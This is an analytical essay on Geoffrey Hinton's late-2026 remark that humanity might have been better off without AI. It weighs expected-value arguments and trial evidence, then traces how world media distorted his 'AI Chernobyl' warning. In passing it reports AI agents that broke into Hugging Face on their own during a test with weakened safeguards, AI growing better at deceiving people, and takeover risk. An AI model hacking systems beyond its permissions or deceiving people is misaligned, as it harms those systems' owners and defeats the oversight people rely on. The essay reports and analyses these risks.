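EconoTimes reports that Hinton questioned whether developing AI had been the right choice, while the words in TechRadar's headline concern only how things turn out. Whether the choice was right depends on what AI's developers knew at the time, rather than on how it turned out. For example, a surgeon who recommends an operation that saves 99 patients in 100 has not made a mistake when the hundredth dies.

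For most of Hinton's career, AI researchers had little reason to stop. In 1986 he helped to popularise backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, when the networks were tiny. TechRadar quotes him as saying in 2025 that ten years earlier he "didn't believe we'd get here". The companies that train frontier models in 2026 can't say the same, since several of their chief executives have issued warnings. Someone could therefore think the 1986 research was reasonable even though it led to a reckless race in 2026.

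After winning the Nobel Prize in October 2024, Hinton told reporters that some regret is guilt over doing something you knew was wrong, but that his was about something he would do again in the same circumstances, even though it might end badly. Fortune (2024) called him "a walking paradox" because the discovery that made him famous now worried him constantly.

Hinton has been unsure for at least a year whether humanity would have been better off without AI, so his "might" in November 2026 is not much of a change. When Bloomberg TV asked him in October 2025 whether he would go back and stop AI, he paused and said he didn't know (Ma, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech giants can’t profit from their astronomical investments*). Two months later he told CNN that he was probably more worried than when he left Google, partly because AI had become better at deceiving people. But he still wasn't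 sure that the risks outweighed the benefits (Ma, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get*).

Hinton's departure from Google is weak evidence of remorse. In 2023 he said he had left so that he could speak freely. But in September 2025 he said he had left because he was 75, could no longer program as well as before and wanted to retire. Since he was leaving anyway, he said, he could talk about the risks (Ma, 2026, *‘Godfather of AI’ says the technology will create massive unemployment*). His campaigning since then is better evidence that he feels responsible. In October 2026 he and about 400 other scientists called for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*).

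### How a small chance of losing everything affects the answer

Suppose the future is worth 100 points without AI, 110 if AI goes well, and 0 if AI permanently destroys it. Making everything people value a tenth better would be an enormous gain. But if the chance of destruction is 10%, the expected value of building AI is 0.9 × 110 = 99, slightly worse than not building it, even though everyone gains nine times out of ten. If the chance is 5%, the expected value is 104.5, so building AI is the better bet.

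In general, if success improves the future by a fraction g, building AI is worthwhile only if the probability of disaster is below

g / (1 + g)

If AI made the future 10% better, it would be worth the risk only if the chance of human extinction were below about 9%. If it made the future 50% better, that limit would rise to 33%. Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%, which is too high to justify the 10% gain but low enough to justify the 50% gain. Nobody has measured the chance of extinction or the size of the gain.

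Hinton defends his worry by comparing AI to a risky bus ride. "If, for example, you're told there was a 10% possibility of a bus crashing", he said, you wouldn't get on. You would refuse because you'd gain only a ride and could wait for the next bus. A patient with a fatal illness might well accept an operation with the same risk. Unlike bus passengers, who choose to board, most people also had no say in whether companies built frontier models.

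Jensen Huang of Nvidia objects that the 10–20% figure is "not grounded on science". He is right that it isn't derived from data, but a much lower figure would be no more scientific. Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific.

An AI Chernobyl barely affects whether humanity would have been better off without AI. A week without working banks would do great harm, but a week is about 0.2% of a decade, and people would recover. Hinton says of an AI takeover that "you don't get a second chance", and a permanent loss like that could make the whole technology a mistake.

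### Which AI, compared with what

"AI" can mean all machine learning, including spam filters and software that analyzes X-rays, or only frontier models. In the quoted remarks, Hinton doesn't specify which he means. Most of the danger he describes comes from frontier models, and people could have had the X-ray software without them.

The alternative matters too. Never building AI is one possibility, but people could also have built it later and more carefully. Suppose each year is worth 1 point without AI and 1.5 with it. Building it now carries a 10% chance of losing everything at once, and waiting 20 years halves that chance:

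| | Expected value over 50 years | Expected value over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Never build AI | 50 | 1,000 |
| Build it now | 67.5 | 1,350 |
| Build it in 20 years | 62.75 | 1,416.5 |

If only the next 50 years count, building AI now is the best choice, because waiting 20 years uses up too much of that time. Over 1,000 years, waiting is better, because the lower risk adds far more value than the 20-year delay loses. Never building AI has the lowest value over both periods. But waiting helps only if people use the time to make AI safer. If the risk were still 10% after 20 years, the value over 1,000 years would be 1,343, slightly less than the value of building it now.

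Hinton's policy views fit the bottom row better than the top one. According to 虎嗅网, he said in an October 2026 interview that people shouldn't reject AI over its risks, because it is too valuable in science, medicine and education. A month later he told Kennedy that he wanted to slow everything down.

### Benefits and harms measured so far

Some of the best evidence that AI has been beneficial comes from radiology, a profession Hinton once expected it to replace. In Sweden's MASAI trial, Hernström and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI. The software sent the riskiest scans to two radiologists and the rest to one. Screening detected 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. A follow-up in The Lancet in January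 2026 found slightly fewer cancers appearing between screenings in the AI group, 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial has not shown that AI saves lives, but finding more cancers with less work is a gain. Because the software was a specialised image reader, the trial is weak evidence on whether frontier models are worth their risks.

Driverless cars are another specialised use of AI. Hinton said in December 2025 that they will kill people, but "far fewer people than ordinary drivers". Kusano and colleagues (2025), a team at the driverless-taxi company Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles driven by its cars with the record of human drivers in the same cities. The cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries. Waymo analysed its own cars, but the difference is large. The study is weaker evidence about deaths, because average American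 drivers would cause fewer than one death over that distance.

Hinton has also called personal AI tutors "bad news for universities but good news for people", as Nola reports. Two randomised trials published in 2025 suggest that whether students benefit depends on the tutor. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) compared one lesson in class with another at home with an AI tutor for 194 Harvard physics students. The median gain was more than twice as large with the tutor, and the students spent less time on the lesson. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) tested chatbots for maths practice among nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who used an ordinary chatbot did better during practice, but scored 17% lower in an exam without it than those who had practised without a chatbot. A version that gave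 hints instead of answers did no significant harm, perhaps because students still had to think for themselves.

The evidence on jobs is less clear because nobody can randomly assign AI to an economy. Hinton said in December 2025 that AI could already replace call-centre workers. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers at one company and found that an AI assistant helped them solve 15% more problems an hour on average. An employer could use that gain to cut jobs or to answer customers faster. Ma reports that in a 2025 New York Fed survey, companies using AI were much more likely to retrain their employees than to fire them.

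Young workers may be losing more. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found a 13% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, using American payroll records. The study controlled for changes that affected a whole company, so it is better evidence than the often-quoted 30% fall in job openings since ChatGPT appeared. ChatGPT was released when openings were unusually high and interest rates were rising, so openings would probably have fallen anyway.

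Hinton also fears that AI could help someone build a biological weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a study of 153 novices in a real laboratory, some of whom had access to AI models. Access made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of tasks. This result is reassuring about mid-2025 models, but much less so about those of late 2026.

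### Who would get the gains

Suppose ten people earn 10 each. AI then raises one person's income to 100 and lowers everyone else's to 8. Total income rises from 100 to 172, but nine of the ten people are poorer. Whether the group is better off depends on whether it is judged by its total income or by how most of its members fare.

Hinton told the Financial Times in September 2025 that rich people would use AI to replace workers, which would "make a few people much richer and most people poorer". He bases this partly on what companies are spending. NDTV's *Musk Will Get Richer, Many Will Lose Jobs* (2025) reports that Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon planned to raise their annual investment from $360 billion to $420 billion. Hinton believes such sums can pay off only if AI replaces human labour.

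That conclusion is too strong, because a company can also profit by selling more. Hinton himself says that if AI made doctors five times as efficient, people could have five times as much health care for the same price, and that patients nearly always want more. Jobs are in greater danger where demand is limited. A company that receives a fixed number of complaints would need fewer people to answer them if AI made each person more efficient.

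Hinton rejects Sam Altman's idea of paying everyone a basic income because it "won't deal with human dignity", meaning the value people get from having a job. His larger worry about a divided society is harder to assess. Measured job losses are still far too small to cause severe social division, but they could grow quickly if AI took over many occupations at once.

Hinton blames inequality on "how we organise society" rather than on AI. A government could tax the profits from AI and share them, so inequality is a good reason to wish that nobody had developed AI only if governments won't do this. Hinton seems to doubt that they will.

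### Arguments for having built it

The most direct objection to Hinton's remark is that AI has already done enough good to justify its development. No later disaster can undo the benefit to a woman whose cancer AI helped to find early, and slowing AI down would leave other patients waiting. This is a strong argument for medical AI, but it doesn't settle the question for frontier models, because past benefits don't show that the chance of a permanent loss is small.

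Another objection is that somebody else would have built AI anyway. In 2023 Hinton consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that someone else would have done his work if he hadn't (Daniel, 2023, *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*). The earlier work of Seppo Linnainmaa and Paul Werbos supports this, since they had worked out the essentials of backpropagation in the 1970s. Without Hinton, neural networks would probably have arrived some years later.

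Hinton seems to recognise the argument's limits by calling it an excuse. It reduces one scientist's responsibility but doesn't make the result better for humanity. As in the prisoner's dilemma between AI companies, everyone might gain from an agreement to wait. In 2023 Hinton thought such an agreement was hopeless. He called a pause "utterly unrealistic" and said that China would not stop if the United States did. He wanted development to continue, with comparable resources going into safety. His support in 2026 for slowing down is a bigger change than his remark about humanity being better off.

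The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and argue that its effects can spread only as fast as people, organisations and institutions change, which usually takes decades. If they are right, AI has no fixed value to add up today, because much of the good and harm it does depends on how schools, employers and governments use it. The Turkish trial fits this view, since the same model did harm as an ordinary chatbot but not as a carefully designed tutor.

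Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works less well for harms that need no organisation's cooperation. Hospitals took years to adopt software that reads scans, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face needed only a few days. Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this by urging governments to build resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from shocks. That would limit the damage from a blackout or a banking failure but help much less against a takeover.

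## How the warning spread and changed in the world's media

The Guardian published its interview with Hinton on Tuesday 3 November 2026. The next day, in less than twelve hours, at least six other outlets reported on it in English, Chinese, Turkish, Danish and Greek. By 9 November, reports had also appeared in Russian, Spanish, French, Italian, Ukrainian and Lithuanian. All these reports are based on one interview, so their number is not evidence that Hinton is right.

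### The coverage from 3 to 20 November

EconoTimes was among the first to report the warning, shortly after 1 a.m. GMT on 4 November. It mentioned Three Mile Island but not Chernobyl. Two hours later, the Chinese technology account 新智元 posted a few sentences under the title *辛顿点名奥特曼马斯克扎克伯格 年底或现AI版切尔诺贝利* (2026). Longer reports followed that day from Sputnik Türkiye's *Yapay zekanın babası Hinton'dan korkutan uyarı* (2026), from Madsen in Denmark, from Newpost.gr's *Ο «νονός» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης προειδοποιεί* (2026) in Greece, and from 快科技's *AI教父辛顿* (2026), which the Chinese portal 凤凰网 carried.

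Antipov published the Russian version on 5 November, and Landymore published an American one in Futurism on 7 November. On Sunday 8 November, RT en Español's *El 'padrino' de la IA* (2026) covered the story in Spanish, Loupia's *Et si le monde se portait mieux sans IA ?* (2026) in French, and the newspaper Corriere della Sera in Italian. Ukrainian and more Italian reports followed on Monday. By the end of that week, most new reports were about Hinton's visit to Dublin.

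These reports came from web searches. Searches for Hinton and Chernobyl favour articles with both words in the headline and mostly miss radio, television and paywalled newspapers. The reports can therefore show how the warning changed, but not how common each change was or how many people saw it.

### The deadline moved closer

Hinton's warning ran to the end of 2027, but some outlets suggested the disaster would come sooner. 新智元's headline said that an AI Chernobyl might come at the end of the year, though the post added "or next year". The Ukrainian site InternetUA put the catastrophe "in the coming months". The shortest deadline was in a Greek headline of 12 November, bankingnews.gr's *Φυλαχτείτε... «Νέο Chernobyl» προ των πυλών* (2026), which predicted a disaster of biblical size before New Year's Day, seven weeks later. The article underneath gave both 2026 and 2027, which extended the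 deadline to thirteen and a half months.

Translation can unintentionally shorten a deadline. Corriere's headline, which Zazoom Social News' *Il Nobel Hinton* (2026) copied, began with "Entro il 2027". In Italian, that phrase normally includes all of 2027. The same day, Williams published an English article titled "By 2027 we could witness a Chernobyl of artificial intelligence", which looks like a literal translation. In English, "by 2027" usually means before 2027 begins.

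Other details suggest that Williams's article went from English into Italian and back. Hinton had said he was not a "doomer", but Williams quotes him as saying "I am not a catastrophist", which resembles the Italian "catastrofista". Hinton had also said that a disaster would make "them" take notice, meaning world leaders other than Trump. Williams quotes him as saying it would force "everyone" to do so, which turns a prediction about politicians into one about the general public. *Il Nobel Geoffrey Hinton avverte* (Pace, 2026) also has "tutti", the Italian for "everyone".

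Some outlets changed Hinton's "might" as well as the date. He said that humanity might have been better off without AI, but Newpost.gr reported that he thought this very likely, and Sputnik Türkiye made it "If only we hadn't invented it". On the Chernobyl prediction, however, some of the stronger wording was more accurate. Loupia wrote that Hinton "announces" a Chernobyl, which is closer to his flat "we'll see" than EconoTimes' "could".

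### The cause and the size of the disaster

Landymore turned two alternatives into one chain of events, in which a brownout takes down the financial system. Futurism's headline also put "Blackout" in quotation marks, although Hinton said "brownout".

The two Greek outlets changed the scale in opposite directions. Newpost.gr wrote of an attack that could bring down one country's power generation or financial system. bankingnews.gr described a worldwide financial paralysis and a regional or national blackout, and added nuclear power stations to the facilities affected. It also called the coming blow irreparable, which contradicts Hinton's remark that people could recover, and mistook the interview for an article by Hinton.

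快科技 changed the cause of the disaster, writing that the AI Chernobyl would be an attack by hackers using AI, not a science-fiction rebellion by AI. Hinton's quoted words don't specify who would direct the attack, so they don't rule out AI acting on its own. The preceding sentence in 快科技 mentions the agents that broke into Hugging Face on their own, but this version gives readers little reason to connect that incident with the disaster.

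Newpost.gr similarly reassured readers that Hinton does not believe AI will become conscious and kill everyone like a Hollywood villain. But two weeks later Hinton told Kennedy that there was "a significant chance" of AI exterminating humanity, and he has said that he thinks AI is already conscious. So the retellings did not always make the warning more frightening, and some replaced an uncomfortable claim with a familiar one.

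The most extreme change came on the day of the Dublin meeting, when B.T. reported Christiano's warning about losing control under the headline "AI will kill us in three years". Sanganee based the report on an article in The Telegraph whose web address contains the words "could kill", so the Danish headline seems to have changed a possibility into a certainty.

### Reports that corrected a misreading

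Several journalists saw that readers might expect a nuclear accident. InternetUA explained that Hinton was comparing the scale of the consequences, not forecasting a nuclear explosion. Madsen and Antipov gave similar explanations, and Landymore and RT en Español wrote that he did not necessarily mean a nuclear accident. InternetUA's explanation is still misleading, because Hinton was mainly comparing the effect on people's attention.

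Sputnik Türkiye pointed out that the scenarios were projections. Antipov added that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during an internal test with weakened safeguards, not in ordinary use of ChatGPT. InternetUA overcorrected when it warned that reports about Australian health systems did not amount to a confirmed break-in, because the Medicare portal had in fact been breached.

### What the retellings left out

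Hinton said that people could recover from the disaster, and he proposed that independent experts examine AI models before companies release them. These are the most useful parts of the warning for anyone deciding how worried to be or what to ask of a government. Ten of the reports on the Guardian interview treated them as follows:

| Date | Report | Language | Says people could recover | Mentions independent testing |
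|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 November | EconoTimes | English | No | No |
| 4 November | Sputnik Türkiye | Turkish | No | Yes |
| 4 November | Madsen | Danish | No | Yes |
| 4 November | 快科技 | Chinese | No | Yes |
| 4 November | Newpost.gr | Greek | No | No |
| 5 November | Antipov | Russian | Yes | Yes |
| 8 November | RT en Español | Spanish | Yes | Yes |
| 8 November | Williams | English | Yes | No |
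| 9 November | Pace | Italian | No | No |
| 9 November | InternetUA | Ukrainian | No | No |

Half the reports mention the testing, three mention recovery, and only Antipov and RT en Español mention both. The Russian state owns RT and Sputnik and may have welcomed a story that criticises American executives. RT's version is still one of the most complete and specifies that companies would have to present strong statistical evidence to an independent authority.

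### Why the name, the date and the disaster survived

All ten reports kept Hinton's name and the date, and all except EconoTimes kept the Chernobyl comparison. This fits *The Structure of Foreign News* (1965), in which Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge argued that an event is more likely to become news abroad if it is negative, unambiguous, connected with famous people and easy for the audience to relate to. A Nobel laureate's prediction of a Chernobyl by a given year meets all four conditions, while statistical evidence for an independent authority meets none.

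Hinton's fame also saves journalists from having to explain his work, since readers who have never heard of a neural network can understand "godfather of AI". Some outlets exaggerated his authority further. InternetUA called him the creator of AI, and Newpost.gr credited him with inventing the neural network in the 1970s, although Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had described one about three decades earlier.

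Chernobyl needs even less explanation, particularly in the countries it affected. The plant is about 100 kilometres from Kyiv, and Lithuania ran reactors of the same general design until the end of 2009. 15min headlined its Lithuanian report *„Mūsų laukia Černobylis“* ("Chernobyl awaits us"). By 20 November the comparison was so recognisable that Channel 4 News used it in the headline of an article mainly about superintelligence.

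Bad news also attracts readers. In *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023), Robertson and colleagues analysed experiments in which the American site Upworthy had shown readers different headlines for the same stories. Each additional negative word in a headline of average length raised the click-through rate by 2.3%. The effect is small, but it gives editors a reason to prefer "biblical" to "could recover".

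People distort warnings even when they have no commercial reason to. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015), Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier gave volunteers articles about the benefits and harms of triclosan, a disinfectant. Each volunteer told the next person in a chain about it. The accounts became shorter and less accurate along the chain, but people's sense of the danger survived better than the facts. Hinton's warning changed in much the same way, although journalists, unlike the volunteers, could go back to the original interview.

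Many people read only an article's headline. For those who read on, accurate text only partly corrects a misleading headline. Ecker and colleagues found in *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (2014) that such headlines affected what people remembered and inferred even after they had read the whole article.

### Whether alarming messages change beliefs or behaviour

Hinton wants people to pay attention, so it matters whether frightening messages work. The broadest evidence is *Appealing to Fear* (2015), in which Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. Frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. A typical person who saw such a message ended up further in that direction than about 61% of those who did not. The effect was larger when the message also told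 people what they could do about the danger.

Most of this research concerns personal risks such as smoking, which a frightened person can act to reduce. A newspaper reader cannot test a frontier model or disconnect a substation from the internet. That reader can at most support a policy, and half of the reports in the table did not describe the one Hinton proposed.

A closer test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Hoes and Gilardi showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain different headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, without making them less worried about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence that a headline can change what people say they fear shortly afterwards, but not that the worry lasts or leads to anything.

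Research on climate change suggests that getting people to act is harder than getting them to share information. Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested 11 kinds of message on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The gloomy message increased sharing on social media the most, but none of the 11 increased how much tedious work people would do to have real trees planted. If people respond to AI warnings in the same way, frightening versions of Hinton's warning will spread further than calm ones without leading more people to write to parliament.

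### What the polls can and cannot show

Americans were already worried about AI before Hinton spoke to the Guardian. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, published on 8 October, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Neither question was about power cuts or banks, and some people may think AI is moving too fast because of jobs or schools. Both polls came before 3 November, so they can serve only as a baseline.

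The effect of one interview would be hard to detect in a later poll. Suppose one adult in ten heard the warning and a fifth of those changed their answer. The result would move by two percentage points. If two polls each question 1,000 people and about 64% give a certain answer, chance alone can produce a four-point difference between them. Each poll would need roughly 4,400 people to distinguish a two-point change from chance.

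The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share answering "more concerned" rose from 38% of 11,004 adults in December 2022 to 52% of 11,201 in August 2023. Between those surveys, Hinton left Google and warned about AI in media around the world, but ChatGPT also spread, and Musk and others called for a pause in AI development. Pew's figures don't show how much each of these contributed to the rise. In June 2025 the share was 50% of 5,023 adults, almost unchanged despite two more years of warnings.

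November 2026 was just as crowded. Christiano's lectures, the Paris Call, the Dublin summit, California's suit against OpenAI and the British announcement of a rise in AI-assisted attacks all came between the interview and the end of the month. An experiment could separate the warning's effect from the effects of these events by showing randomly chosen people either Hinton's own words, the Greek headline or an unrelated story, and questioning them again some weeks later. No poll from that autumn did this, so no data isolate the warning's effect on the public.

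The warning's effect on governments is also hard to establish. Australia announced its AI safety regulator a week after the interview, but it was responding to the Medicare breach. António Costa must have begun planning the Dublin summit before the interview appeared.
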